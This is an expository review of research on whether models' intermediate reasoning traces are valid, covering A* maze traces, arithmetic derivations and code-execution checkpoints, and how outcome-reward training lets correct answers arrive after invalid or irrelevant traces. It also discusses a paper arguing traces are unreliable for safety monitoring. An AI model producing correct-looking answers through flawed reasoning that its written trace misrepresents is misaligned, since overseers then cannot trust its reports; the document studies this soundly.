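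One task, carrying out a series of operations on a matrix, closely resembles tracing a program. On such tasks, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to a general plan or a partial list of the operations, without the intermediate matrices. Such a trace contains few values, so a checker would find few wrong ones. Yu and colleagues prevented much of the decline by first fine-tuning the model on a small set of good traces, or by adding their two measures to the reward. With the added reward, the model was as accurate as with outcome reward alone, and its answers depended more on what it had written.

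## Small models trained on traces that can be checked exactly

Most of the evidence from mathematics depends on a language model as judge, and such judges miss errors. Researchers can avoid using a judge by training a small model to write its traces in a fixed notation that a program can check line by line. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving a route through a maze. A correct trace is therefore a record of a program running, much like the execution trace of a Python function, except that the models never see the program's code and have to learn its rules from examples.

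### Writing out A* search

Each maze is a 30 by 30 grid of cells, some of which are walls. The model receives the start, the goal and the walls, and answers with a plan, which is a route from start to goal. A plan is correct if every move goes from a free cell to a neighbouring free cell and the last move ends at the goal, even if the route isn't the shortest.

A* keeps two lists. The open list holds cells that the search has reached but not yet explored from, and the closed list holds cells it has finished with. For each cell n, the algorithm calculates

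f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. At each step, A* takes the open cell with the smallest f, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. Once it has closed the goal, it follows its path back to the start, and that path is the plan.

Each entry in the trace records one operation, starting with "create" when A* adds a cell to the open list or "close" when it moves a cell to the closed list. The cell's coordinates follow, then g and h. In an invented example, a 3-by-3 grid has the start at (0, 0), the goal at (2, 0) and a wall between them at (1, 0). Starting with the entry that closes the start cell, the trace begins like this:

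```
close  0 0 c0 c2
create 0 1 c1 c3
close  0 1 c1 c3
create 0 2 c2 c4
create 1 1 c2 c2
close  1 1 c2 c2
```

The search closes (1, 1) before (0, 2) because (1, 1) has the lower f value (4 versus 6). It then continues through (2, 1) to the goal.

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a validator that carries out each operation in the trace, in order, on its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if it finds any of seven errors.

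- **Parsing error:** the text is not a well-formed "create" or "close" entry.
- **Wall exploration:** the operation names a wall, such as "create 1 0".
- **Invalid neighbour:** the trace creates a cell that isn't next to the one it has just closed, such as (2, 1) straight after closing (0, 1).
- **Already closed:** the trace closes a cell for a second time.
- **Not in open list:** the trace closes a cell that it never created, for example (1, 1) if the fifth line above were missing.
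- **Goal not reached:** the trace ends before it closes the goal.
- **Trace-plan mismatch:** the plan differs from the route that the operations produce.

A search that avoids the first six errors always finds a legal route, and the seventh check requires the model to give that same route as its answer. So a trace that passes should come with a correct plan.

But none of the seven errors covers the rule that A* must close the cell with the smallest f, and Valmeekam and colleagues state that they don't check traces or plans for optimality. In the example, a model could close (0, 2) before (1, 1), which A* would never do, and its trace would still pass the validator. A valid trace is therefore a legal search of the maze, but not necessarily a correct run of A*.

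The models use the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a vocabulary of 944 tokens, which reduces them to about 380 million parameters. They start from random weights and train only on mazes. The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which produces no loops, so only one direct route connects any two cells. They trained another on 500,000 mazes in the style of Searchformer, an earlier model that imitates A*. In these mazes, 30% to 50% of the cells are randomly placed walls and the passages may form loops, so several plans can be correct.

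All the training traces came from a working A* program, but the models sometimes produced invalid ones. The Wilson-maze model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct plans had valid traces. The Searchformer-style model solved 56.2% of new Searchformer-style mazes, and 81.1% of its correct plans had valid traces. The original Searchformer models, which another team had trained, also produced many correct plans after invalid traces.

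### Validity before and after GRPO

The researchers then trained both models further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes each, sampling 16 responses per maze. The table shows each model's results on its own kind of maze. The last two columns are shares of all mazes, which we get by multiplying the accuracy by the share of correct plans with valid or invalid traces.

| Model and checkpoint | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans | Correct plan, valid trace | Correct plan, invalid trace |
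|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchformer-style, 0 | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% | 10.6% |
| Searchformer-style, 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 53.8% | 28.6% |
| Searchformer-style, 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7% | 50.4% |
| Wilson, 0 | 79.9% | 97.1% | 77.6% | 2.3% |
| Wilson, 70 | 88.9% | 97.9% | 87.0% | 1.9% |
| Wilson, 140 | 89.6% | 98.2% | 88.0% | 1.6% |

For the Searchformer-style model, flawed positives (correct plans with invalid traces) rose from about 11% of all mazes (56.2% × 0.189) to about 50% (89.1% × 0.566). Part of this increase comes from mazes the model could not solve before. But the share of mazes with both a correct plan and a valid trace also fell, from 45.6% to 38.7%, after rising in the first half of training. So the model became less likely to write a valid trace. A separate count of errors supports this. Across all five kinds of test maze, 39.7% of the model's responses had an error-free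 trace before GRPO, 41.8% at checkpoint 70 and 32.8% at checkpoint 140.

The types of error also changed. Parsing errors fell from 31.1% to 21.7% of responses, while traces that closed a cell outside the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. The traces became better formed but more often skipped a step that should have come first, as with the skipped subtraction in the Python example. The validator records only the first error in each trace, so these figures exclude any later errors.

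The Wilson-maze model, by contrast, gained almost ten points in accuracy, and its validity rose slightly, staying between 97% and 98%. The model had not trained on mazes generated by depth-first search, which have long corridors. On these, validity among correct plans rose from 87.4% to 92.9%. This increase is weak evidence of an improvement, because another table in the paper gives the same model's validity before GRPO as 92.0% rather than 87.4%.

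The abstract of *Beyond Semantics* says that accuracy rose without "any improvements in trace validity", a stronger claim than these mixed results support. The main text says that GRPO does not consistently improve validity, which fits the results for both models. Each model had only one GRPO run, so we don't know how much the large drop would vary across repeated runs.

Valmeekam and colleagues don't explain why the two models diverged, but the loops may be part of the reason. In a Wilson maze only one direct route is correct, so an error-prone search has little chance of ending in an acceptable plan. In a maze with loops, many plans earn the reward, in the same way that many wrong totals earn it when a function returns only True or False. The Searchformer-style model's validity also fell on Wilson mazes, from 89.0% to 52.1%, so if loops are a cause, it is because they were in the training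 mazes. However, the starting models also differed, and no experiment varied only the loops.

The drop is hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' theorem that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning, because a valid trace here should always earn the reward, while an invalid one only sometimes does. The network may have learned a shortcut on some mazes and applied it to the rest, a possibility the theorem leaves out.

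### Traces from the wrong maze

If models solve mazes by carrying out the search they write down, training them on wrong traces should make their plans fail. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by shuffling the A* search traces in the training data, so that each maze kept its correct plan but came with the trace of a search through a different maze. The table shows how many mazes of each kind the resulting models solved. The Drunkard's Walk mazes are cave-like spaces with loops, carved out by a random walk.

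| Training data | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, plans only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

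None of the swapped models' traces were valid. Most of them closed a cell outside the open list or ran into a wall, as expected from a search of a different maze. Yet these models did about as well on Wilson mazes as those trained on correct traces, and much better on mazes with loops. The researchers repeated the Searchformer-style comparison with different starting weights, and the swapped model again scored higher on every kind of maze. GRPO then raised the swapped models' scores to 99.5% on Wilson mazes and 98.5% on Searchformer-style mazes, but none of their correct plans had a valid trace.

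The Wilson results, compared with the 10% for plans alone, show that writing a trace can help a model a great deal even when the trace has nothing to do with the maze. It is less clear why. A trace gives the model many more tokens, and so more computation, before it answers. The researchers think consistency matters more than meaning. When they swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell as the swapped share grew, then recovered as swapped traces came to make up most of the set.

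They also ran GRPO on these partly swapped models. On Wilson mazes, validity among correct plans rose only in the model whose training traces were mostly correct. It went from 84.9% to 91.9% with a quarter of the traces swapped, but fell from 81.2% to 73.6% with half swapped and from 30.3% to 13.2% with three quarters swapped. Accuracy rose in all three models, to between 82% and 91%.

### Longer problems and longer traces

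A program that implements A* works as well on long searches as on short ones. To test whether a model does too, Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose correct traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of its correct plans had valid traces. It solved only 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 51.8% of its correct plans for those had valid traces.

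This decline is partly because a longer trace has more places to go wrong. If the model made errors at a constant rate per token, going from a typical length of 2,250 tokens to 4,250 would lower validity from 88% to roughly 78%. Actual validity was far lower, so the model must also have made more errors per token at the unfamiliar lengths. It did better on mazes shorter than any in training, solving 72.8% of them with 93.2% validity.

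The length of a model's trace was also an unreliable sign of how hard the maze was. The researchers measured difficulty by the length of the trace that A* produces. For the original Wilson-maze model, the correlation between the two lengths over all the test mazes was 0.008. The rank correlation was 0.98 on the familiar Wilson mazes, where the model almost always wrote longer traces for harder mazes, but only 0.02 on the unfamiliar Searchformer-style mazes.

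An extreme case was a set of 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, where A* needs very little work. The model solved only 5 and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Trace length did reflect difficulty on familiar mazes, but a long trace may only mean that the problem looks unlike the training data. This matters for interpreting overthinking in larger models.

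### Correct arithmetic from invalid derivations

Puduppully and colleagues found a large gap between right answers and valid traces in models trained without reinforcement learning, which the maze results might suggest is the cause of such gaps. They trained GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters on iGSM, a generator of artificial school arithmetic problems. Each problem describes how quantities depend on one another, for example that one number is 3 more than another. The trace defines the quantities one at a time and calculates their values, replacing each result with its remainder after division by 23. It resembles a short program of assignments, such as w = 18 followed by A = 3 + w = 21.

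The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and all the training traces were valid and contained no unnecessary steps. On new problems with 15 operations, the model answered 98.8% correctly, and only 0.5% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, the hardest in the test, accuracy fell to 58.0%, and 31.6% of the right answers (750 of 2,376) came with an invalid trace. Extra length explains almost none of this increase in invalid traces, because the number of operations grew by only about half, which at a constant error rate per operation would have raised the share from 0.5% to about 0.8%.

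These 750 traces are not all wrong in the same way, and some of the errors are much less serious than others.

| What was wrong with the trace | Number |
|---|---|
| The checker could not parse it, for example because of an undefined symbol | 352 |
| A step used the wrong quantity, but the value came out the same | 234 |
| A step produced a wrong value that did not change the answer | 143 |
| Other errors | 21 |

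In one example from the second row, the problem requires adding 7 to the number of an owl's organs, but the trace adds 7 to the number of its cells. Both numbers are 0, so the result is the same. In the third row, 119 of the 143 wrong values disappeared because a later step multiplied them by zero. These 143 cases are the closest match to the trace 4, 4, 6 in the Python example, and they make up only 6% of the right answers. None of the 750 traces contained an arithmetic mistake, and more than half of the invalid traces also passed every other test that doesn't require comparing them with the problem.

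Another reason to treat 31.6% with caution is that it comes from a weaker model than the one trained by Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM. They reported that their model gave a right answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of the hardest problems. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe but reached only 39.7%. Training for twice as long hardly helped, and the share of right answers with invalid traces was still 29%.

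Ye and colleagues also noticed that their models computed only the quantities a question needed, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, 60% of this model's traces included unnecessary quantities, compared with 0.1% for the original model. A model may therefore leave out unnecessary quantities because its training traces did. Even the original model sometimes computed quantities it didn't need when the researchers changed which quantity the question asked for.

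#### Swapped and shuffled arithmetic

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swapped-trace experiment on iGSM and added a milder kind of damage. They shuffled all the tokens in the first 10% or 30% of the sentences in each training trace. The table shows the share of correct answers after each kind of training.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
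|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped with another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The swapped model's 81.7% comes mainly from short problems. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but at 20 operations it did little better than a model that always answers 0, which scores about 15%. A model trained to answer without traces did slightly better than the swapped model throughout. Unrelated traces didn't improve accuracy here, whereas in mazes they raised it from 10% to 83%.

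The shuffled traces did help, although none passed the checker. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model answered three quarters of the 15-operation problems, about three times as many as the model without traces. One published response opens with a jumble of word fragments and numbers, and the readable sentences that follow use two values from it, 13 and 22, that are correct for the problem. In another response, the model took a 5 from the jumble where it needed a 19, and the answer was wrong. The jumble seems to have held real intermediate results, which may be how the shuffled traces helped. A validity of 0% can therefore mean that a trace has nothing to do with the problem, as with the swapped traces, or that it holds useful work in a form the checker can't read.

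### Whether to read traces as thinking

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) comes from the group that ran the maze study, which overlaps with the iGSM team. The paper asks researchers to stop treating the text before an answer as a model's thoughts. It argues that this text doesn't need to have a meaning people can follow, and that where it has one, the reason may simply be that the training data contained similar explanations. It concludes that people should decide whether to trust an answer by verifying the answer itself, and that relying on traces for safety monitoring in critical settings is unwise. The argument excludes tool calls, since the tools have to be able to interpret those.

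As an alternative, they suggest thinking of the trace as an addition to the prompt. For a question T, there may be some text PA that makes the model more likely to answer correctly when it follows the question:

P(correct answer given T + PA) > P(correct answer given T)

Training would then teach the model to write a useful PA, which might be a calculation or text that makes no sense to a reader. Kambhampati and colleagues call this idea speculative. It fits the swapped-maze results well but doesn't explain what makes a particular addition useful. In their own experiment, showing people an answer with its trace or a summary of the trace made them more likely to accept wrong answers than showing the answer alone. That result supports their warning to users even if many traces turn out to be valid.

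The maze experiments give weaker support to the claim about thinking, because that claim concerns faithfulness and the validator measures only validity. The clearest evidence of unfaithfulness is the trace-plan mismatch, where the written search leads to one route and the model gives another. This was the first error in 8.2% of the Wilson-maze model's responses before GRPO. The swapped traces don't describe a search of the right maze, but the researchers had trained those models to write irrelevant traces. These results show that a model can solve mazes after writing an irrelevant trace, but they don't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores what it writes. Puduppully and colleagues are more careful and state that their experiments do not measure faithfulness.

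#### Larger models

People who build reasoning models have dismissed this kind of criticism. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put "scientific" in "big, big air quotes" when describing papers from the summer of 2025. He called earlier critical results from Apple wrong and attributed them to a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have. He did not name the maze study, and his comments don't address it. But they raise a reasonable doubt, because we may learn little about systems thousands of times larger from models of 124 or 380 million parameters trained on only one kind of puzzle.

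Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), on Wilson mazes with the A* steps written as English sentences. With correct traces, it solved every Wilson maze in the test and 99.3% of the depth-first mazes, and all the traces behind its correct plans were valid. With swapped traces, it solved 98.0% and 76.6%, slightly fewer than the 99.7% and 78.2% it solved when trained on plans alone. The larger model therefore differed from the small ones on these acyclic mazes, because its correct plans reliably came with valid traces and meaningless traces no longer helped. It resembled them on the Drunkard's Walk mazes, where only 33.7% of its correct plans had valid traces. The researchers describe the results as a whole as largely consistent with those from the small models. They did not apply GRPO to the larger model, so we don't know whether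 outcome reward would have made its traces worse.

The gap also appears in pretrained models. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to decide whether statements in propositional logic are true or false. The models first write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Correct verdicts did not always come with valid proofs. This is useful independent confirmation, but with only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right by chance. Tong and colleagues also caution that models fine-tuned on ready-made proofs do not fully represent models that develop their own style of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

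#### Artificial notation and all-or-nothing checks

Another objection comes from Goedecke, who argued in criticising a different study of small models that transforming strings of symbols by a rule is computation, not reasoning. Reasoning, in this view, means choosing between options and noticing wrong turns, and it probably needs human language. The objection is weaker for the mazes, because A* chooses between options and abandons unpromising ones, although its notation has no way to withdraw a mistake. It is weaker still for predicting a program's output, because that task requires following fixed rules. But we can't assume that a model writing freely in English makes the same errors as one that writes "create" and "close".

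The validity test may also make the traces look worse than they are, because a single bad operation makes the whole trace invalid. If a trace has 500 operations and errors are independent, 81% validity means about one error in 2,400 operations, and 43% validity means about one in 600. Step accuracy would be above 99.8% in both cases. The Searchformer-style model may therefore have gone from nearly perfect steps to slightly less perfect ones, but we can't confirm this because the paper doesn't report step accuracy. Such rare errors could matter to someone debugging a program, who may be looking for the one step that went wrong, but someone who wants a general idea of the search would hardly notice them. The test is even stricter on traces that include dead ends, such as those of Tong and colleagues, because an error in an abandoned branch can invalidate the trace even if the final proof is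 sound.

The swapped traces on iGSM are the best reason to think that trace content matters in some tasks. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout but stayed within the same grid, whereas harder iGSM problems need a longer chain of calculations that build on each other. A model can do only a limited number of these steps internally before it has to write something down. Tracing a program works the same way, since the value of `total` after the third number depends on its value after the second. An irrelevant trace is therefore unlikely to help much on a long program. But the model trained on correct iGSM traces needed them for the hard problems and still wrote invalid ones for almost a third of its right answers, so a model may need a trace to reach the right answer even if that trace contains errors.

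## Checking the steps of trained code models against an interpreter

The maze and arithmetic models each learned one artificial task from scratch. Wang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison so far between answer accuracy and step accuracy on ordinary Python programs. Their model StepCodeReasoner, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, predicts the output of inserted print statements. They applied the same check to models trained with outcome reward.

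### Print statements as checkpoints

GPT-4o adds the print statements after each important assignment, after each loop and just before the function returns. The example function might become:

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total -= 1
    print(f'total: {total}')
    return_val = total > 3
    print(f'return_val: {return_val}')
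    return return_val
```

On [4, 3, 2], the interpreter prints `total: 5` and `return_val: True`. The model's input includes the print statements but not their output. For each statement, the model writes a short explanation and then the value it predicts, and after the last one it gives its answer. Each print statement is a checkpoint, and step accuracy here counts only the values at checkpoints. CRUXEval programs have 3.2 checkpoints on average and at most 7.

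This comparison doesn't need a model to judge the steps. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether intermediate values were correct, it was right only 72.6% of the time. Trained models that score steps in mathematics are also unreliable. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) warn in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that these models can reward fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

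The main outcome-reward model in the comparison is CodeReasoner. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) began by reading 50 wrong answers from a model with 7 billion parameters. In 47 of them, the model had understood the code but made a mistake while working through it. In one case it decided that the string "biec" contains the letter "a" and so entered a loop that the program never runs. They therefore trained CodeReasoner in two stages, first on explanations written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and then with GRPO. A right answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or one that exceeded the length limit earned 0.

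Wang and colleagues started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and adapted the same training programs. They trained StepCodeReasoner and another version that learned to write checkpoints in a supervised stage and then received only outcome reward. The table shows the results on CRUXEval output prediction. CodeI/O-7B is an earlier model with supervised training only.

| Model | Training | Step accuracy | Final accuracy |
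|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | none beyond the base model | 51.2% | 75.2% |
| CodeI/O-7B | supervised | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| CodeReasoner-7B | supervised, then outcome reward | 63.5% | 85.6% |
| Wang and colleagues' comparison model | supervised with checkpoints, then outcome reward | 66.3% | 84.5% |
| StepCodeReasoner | supervised with checkpoints, then step and outcome rewards | 80.7% | 91.6% |

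StepCodeReasoner's overall CRUXEval score of 91.1% is lower than the 91.6% here because it also includes the reverse task of finding an input that produces a given output.

### Wrong steps behind right answers

CodeReasoner's final accuracy is 22 points higher than its step accuracy. We can use the two scores to calculate the minimum share of right answers that have wrong steps, but not the exact share, because some of the wrong steps belong to wrong answers.

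Let F be the final accuracy and s the step accuracy, and suppose that every response has the same number of checkpoints. Wrong checkpoints are then 1 − s of the total, and wrong answers contain 1 − F of all checkpoints. Even if every checkpoint in the wrong answers is wrong, the right answers must contain the rest of the wrong checkpoints:

(1 − s) − (1 − F) = F − s

Right answers contain a share F of all checkpoints, so the share of their checkpoints that are wrong is at least

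(F − s) / F

For CodeReasoner this is (0.856 − 0.635) / 0.856, or about 26%. One wrong checkpoint makes a right answer a flawed positive, so at least 26% of the right answers would be flawed positives. The share would be higher if the errors were spread across more answers. For example, if each right answer had three checkpoints and errors fell on them independently, 59% would contain at least one error.

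Assuming equal numbers of checkpoints makes the minimum somewhat too high, because longer programs have more checkpoints and are probably harder. If the programs that CodeReasoner got wrong had 4.5 checkpoints on average, the minimum would fall to about 20%. Even if all of them had seven, the most that any CRUXEval program has, about 7% of the checkpoints in right answers would still be wrong.

The share of checkpoints in right answers that are wrong would be highest if the wrong answers contained no wrong checkpoints. It would then be (1 − s) / F. The table gives the minimum and maximum for each model, again assuming equal numbers of checkpoints.

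| Model | Minimum share of wrong checkpoints in right answers | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32% | 65% |
| CodeI/O-7B | 9% | 69% |
| CodeReasoner-7B | 26% | 43% |
| Wang and colleagues' comparison model | 22% | 40% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 12% | 21% |

We can't rank the models by their minimum values. CodeI/O has the lowest minimum even though its steps are much less accurate than StepCodeReasoner's, because more than a third of its answers are wrong and those answers could contain most of its wrong steps. The true shares could lie anywhere in their ranges, which mostly overlap, so these figures don't show whether CodeReasoner's right answers have fewer wrong steps than the base model's. StepCodeReasoner's range is entirely below those of the two models trained with outcome reward, which suggests a real difference. But it is less than one point below the comparison model's range,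 and uneven numbers of checkpoints could easily make the two overlap.

#### Problems with the published scores

Some of the final scores are doubtful. The base model's 75.2% is the same score the paper gives elsewhere for a 32-billion-parameter model, while Tang and colleagues measured 61.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. With their figure, the base model's minimum would be 16% instead of 32%. Wang and colleagues also give two final scores for their comparison model on the same task, 84.5% and 88.0%. The lower one matches that model's LiveCodeBench score, so it may be a copying error. With the higher score, the minimum would be 25% instead of 22%.

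A more serious concern is that the two accuracy columns may describe different responses. CodeReasoner's final accuracy of 85.6% is the same score that Tang and colleagues reported for prompts without checkpoints. If Wang and colleagues took the final score from those earlier runs and measured only the accuracy of the steps in their own, some of the wrong steps may belong to responses that also ended in wrong answers. The minimum of 26% would then not hold.

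The format could also make the steps look worse than they are. CodeReasoner never trained on checkpoints, and it may have written some correct values in a form that the check rejected. The last checkpoint normally shows the return value, which should match the answer. If it always does, CodeReasoner's earlier checkpoints are right only about 53% of the time, which is surprisingly low for a model that gets 86% of the answers right. However, the comparison model had learned the format before its reinforcement learning, and its step accuracy was only about three points higher than CodeReasoner's, so an unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

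The checkpoints also miss many errors, including those that cancel out inside a loop and mistakes in the explanations between printed values, since a model can write a correct value after a wrong explanation. Together, the figures are good evidence that models trained with outcome reward often write wrong values before right answers, but the exact share is uncertain.

### The effect of outcome reward alone

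The step accuracy table doesn't include a model that had only the supervised stage with checkpoints, so we can't tell from it what outcome reward added. For that we need REval, Chen and colleagues' benchmark of questions about a program's execution. It has separate tasks for predicting a variable's value and type (state), the next line to run (path), whether a given line runs (coverage) and the return value (output).

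Wang et al. and Tang et al. each tested a model after supervised training and again after adding outcome reward. The last row is the average of the four tasks.

| REval task | Wang and colleagues, supervised | With outcome reward | Tang and colleagues, supervised | With outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.582 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.672 |
| Path | 0.421 | 0.532 | 0.473 | 0.514 |
| Coverage | 0.742 | 0.823 | 0.851 | 0.864 |
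| Output | 0.703 | 0.801 | 0.814 | 0.843 |
| Average | 0.612 | 0.712 | 0.694 | 0.723 |

In both experiments, outcome reward improved the models' answers about intermediate states and paths as well as outputs. Neither model had the decline that GRPO caused in one of the maze models, but both still gave the wrong next line nearly half the time.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Wang and colleagues report that the REval average rose ten points from the supervised model's 0.612, but several other tables in the same paper list the supervised model's average as 0.700. This appears to be the same model, because its CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench averages agree across the tables. If 0.700 is correct, outcome reward added only about one point. Tang and colleagues measured a three-point gain, which is closer to one point than to ten.

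Part of the gain may also come from the model finishing more of its responses rather than from better steps. After the supervised stage, CodeReasoner often repeated itself or kept reconsidering until it reached the length limit without answering. About 35% of its responses exceeded the limit at the start of reinforcement learning, compared with about 5% at the end.

Tang and colleagues also applied outcome reward to the base model without the supervised stage. State prediction rose from 0.517 to 0.539 and path prediction from 0.497 to 0.523, but output prediction on REval fell from 0.603 to 0.537. They attribute these weak results to the base model's lack of knowledge about how code runs, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning the model already produces. The full training raised the base model's path score only from 0.497 to 0.514.

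Results for other base models are mixed. The table compares scores before and after the full two-stage training, so it can't separate the effect of outcome reward from that of the supervised stage.

| Base model | CRUXEval output | REval state | REval path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.610 → 0.856 | 0.517 → 0.672 | 0.497 → 0.514 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.796 → 0.912 | 0.600 → 0.799 | 0.610 → 0.606 |
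| Llama3-8B | 0.393 → 0.710 | 0.388 → 0.129 | 0.284 → 0.352 |

The larger Qwen model became much better at predicting variables but no better at predicting the next line. Llama3-8B's output score nearly doubled, while its state score fell by two thirds. Tang and colleagues don't explain this fall, but the model may have stopped answering state questions in the required form. They suspect this happened to SemCoder, another fine-tuned model, which gave no meaningful answers on the state and path tasks. A large improvement in output prediction therefore doesn't guarantee better answers about what happens during the run.

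#### Separate questions and written steps

Because REval's questions are asked separately, a model might track a variable correctly in its own trace but fail when asked about line 7, for example because it miscounts the lines. It might also answer the state question correctly and then write a different value when it predicts the output. We therefore can't subtract the state score from the output score to estimate how many right outputs have wrong steps.

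Chen and colleagues designed a second score that combines the answers to the four questions about the same program and input, in the order coverage, state, path and output. A model scores 1 if all four answers are right, 0.5 if only the output is wrong, 0.25 if the path and output are wrong, and 0.125 if only the coverage answer is right. It scores 0 if a right answer follows a wrong one. For example, a model that predicts True for the example function after giving 6 as the value of `total` would score 0. This score comes close to counting flawed positives, although the answers still come from separate responses. Tang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report only the accuracy on each task, so we don't know how outcome reward affects this score.

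### Wrong steps in the training data

Some of CodeReasoner's wrong steps may come from its supervised stage. Tang and colleagues kept an explanation from the larger model only if it led to the right answer. They acknowledge that this filter lets through wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer, but they believe such cases are "very rare" because the larger model is highly capable.

*Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* gives a reason to doubt that correct outputs come from correct steps. In the study, Qwen3-32B explained how programs reach their outputs, using the CodeI/O method, which also checks the output and gives the model feedback. The explanations reached the correct output 87.3% of the time, but only 73.0% had correct intermediate steps. If every explanation with a wrong output also had a wrong step, then at least 14.3% of all explanations, or about 16% of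 those with correct outputs, reached the correct output despite a wrong step. This estimate is rough because language models judged both the outputs and the steps, and the figure for steps comes from 200 samples.

The flawed list of permutations of "hrf" comes from this data. One entry is "rhn", although the string has no "n", and the final list correctly has "rhf" in its place. A larger model wrote this response as training material, so it isn't evidence of what outcome reward does to a model. It does show how a wrong step can get past a filter that checks only the output and be passed on to another model. The error is closer to a typing mistake than to a misunderstanding of the program, and someone using the trace to debug would probably notice it.

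Using the interpreter at this stage reduced the errors. The researchers ran each program with a debugging tool that records every line and variable, and then had Qwen3-32B rewrite the record as an explanation in English. With this method, 98.3% of the outputs and 91.5% of the intermediate steps were correct. Some errors remained even though the model was given the true values.

### Rewarding each checkpoint

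StepCodeReasoner uses the interpreter during reinforcement learning as well. A correct value at a checkpoint earns a reward of 1 and a wrong value earns 0, and the final answer has its own reward. The algorithm, Bi-Level GRPO, then gives each checkpoint a separate advantage with two parts:

A = A(group) + 0.3 × A(later)

The first part is the usual GRPO calculation, except that it compares the rewards of different responses at the same checkpoint. The second part is 0 if the value is wrong. If the value is right, it is 1 plus the average reward of the later checkpoints in the same response, so a correct value counts for more when correct values follow it. Wang and colleagues added this part to favour steps that help the model get the rest of the run right.

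Suppose the model writes five responses for [4, 3, 2]. Three give 5 for `total`, two skip the subtraction and give 6, and all five then give True for `return_val` and for the answer. Under outcome reward, all five get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. The table shows what each checkpoint contributes under Bi-Level GRPO.

| Checkpoint and value | A(group) | 0.3 × A(later) | Total advantage |
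|---|---|---|---|
| `total: 5` (3 responses) | +0.82 | +0.60 | +1.42 |
| `total: 6` (2 responses) | −1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| `return_val: True` (all 5) | 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

The model is now more likely to write 5 and less likely to write 6. The two faulty responses still get a small positive advantage for writing True after 6, because the algorithm checks each value against the interpreter rather than against the value before it.

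Another of the paper's examples shows how much reward a flawed positive can receive. A function changes the case of several strings and joins them, with six checkpoints. The response gets the first three right, then misunderstands a method that makes all letters after the first lowercase, and gets the last three wrong. It writes a wrong return value at the last checkpoint but then gives the correct answer. The reward is 1.48 out of 2, compared with 2 for a fully correct response and 0.48 for one with three correct checkpoints and a wrong answer. The step rewards reduce the reward for flawed reasoning but leave an incentive to reach the right answer by any route. The example illustrates the scoring better than it shows what models do, because the response describes its own steps as flawed and refers to a ground-truth answer that a model wouldn't have.

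#### What step rewards added

After the same supervised stage, training with step rewards instead of an outcome reward raised step accuracy from 66.3% to 80.7%. On REval, state prediction rose from 0.691 to 0.823 and path prediction from 0.532 to 0.631. StepCodeReasoner also used separate prompts for predicting outputs and inputs, but a version without them still scored 0.818 and 0.625 on these two tasks. The prompts mattered more for output prediction on REval, where step rewards raised the score from 0.801 to 0.855 and the separate prompts raised it to 0.918.

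We would expect these results if rewarding correct values teaches a model to produce them. However, Wang and colleagues tested StepCodeReasoner on the same kind of checkpoint it was trained on. They also kept the print statements in the REval programs, so the model could write down a variable's value before answering a question about it. CodeReasoner's REval scores in the same comparison are identical to those from its original test, which had no print statements.

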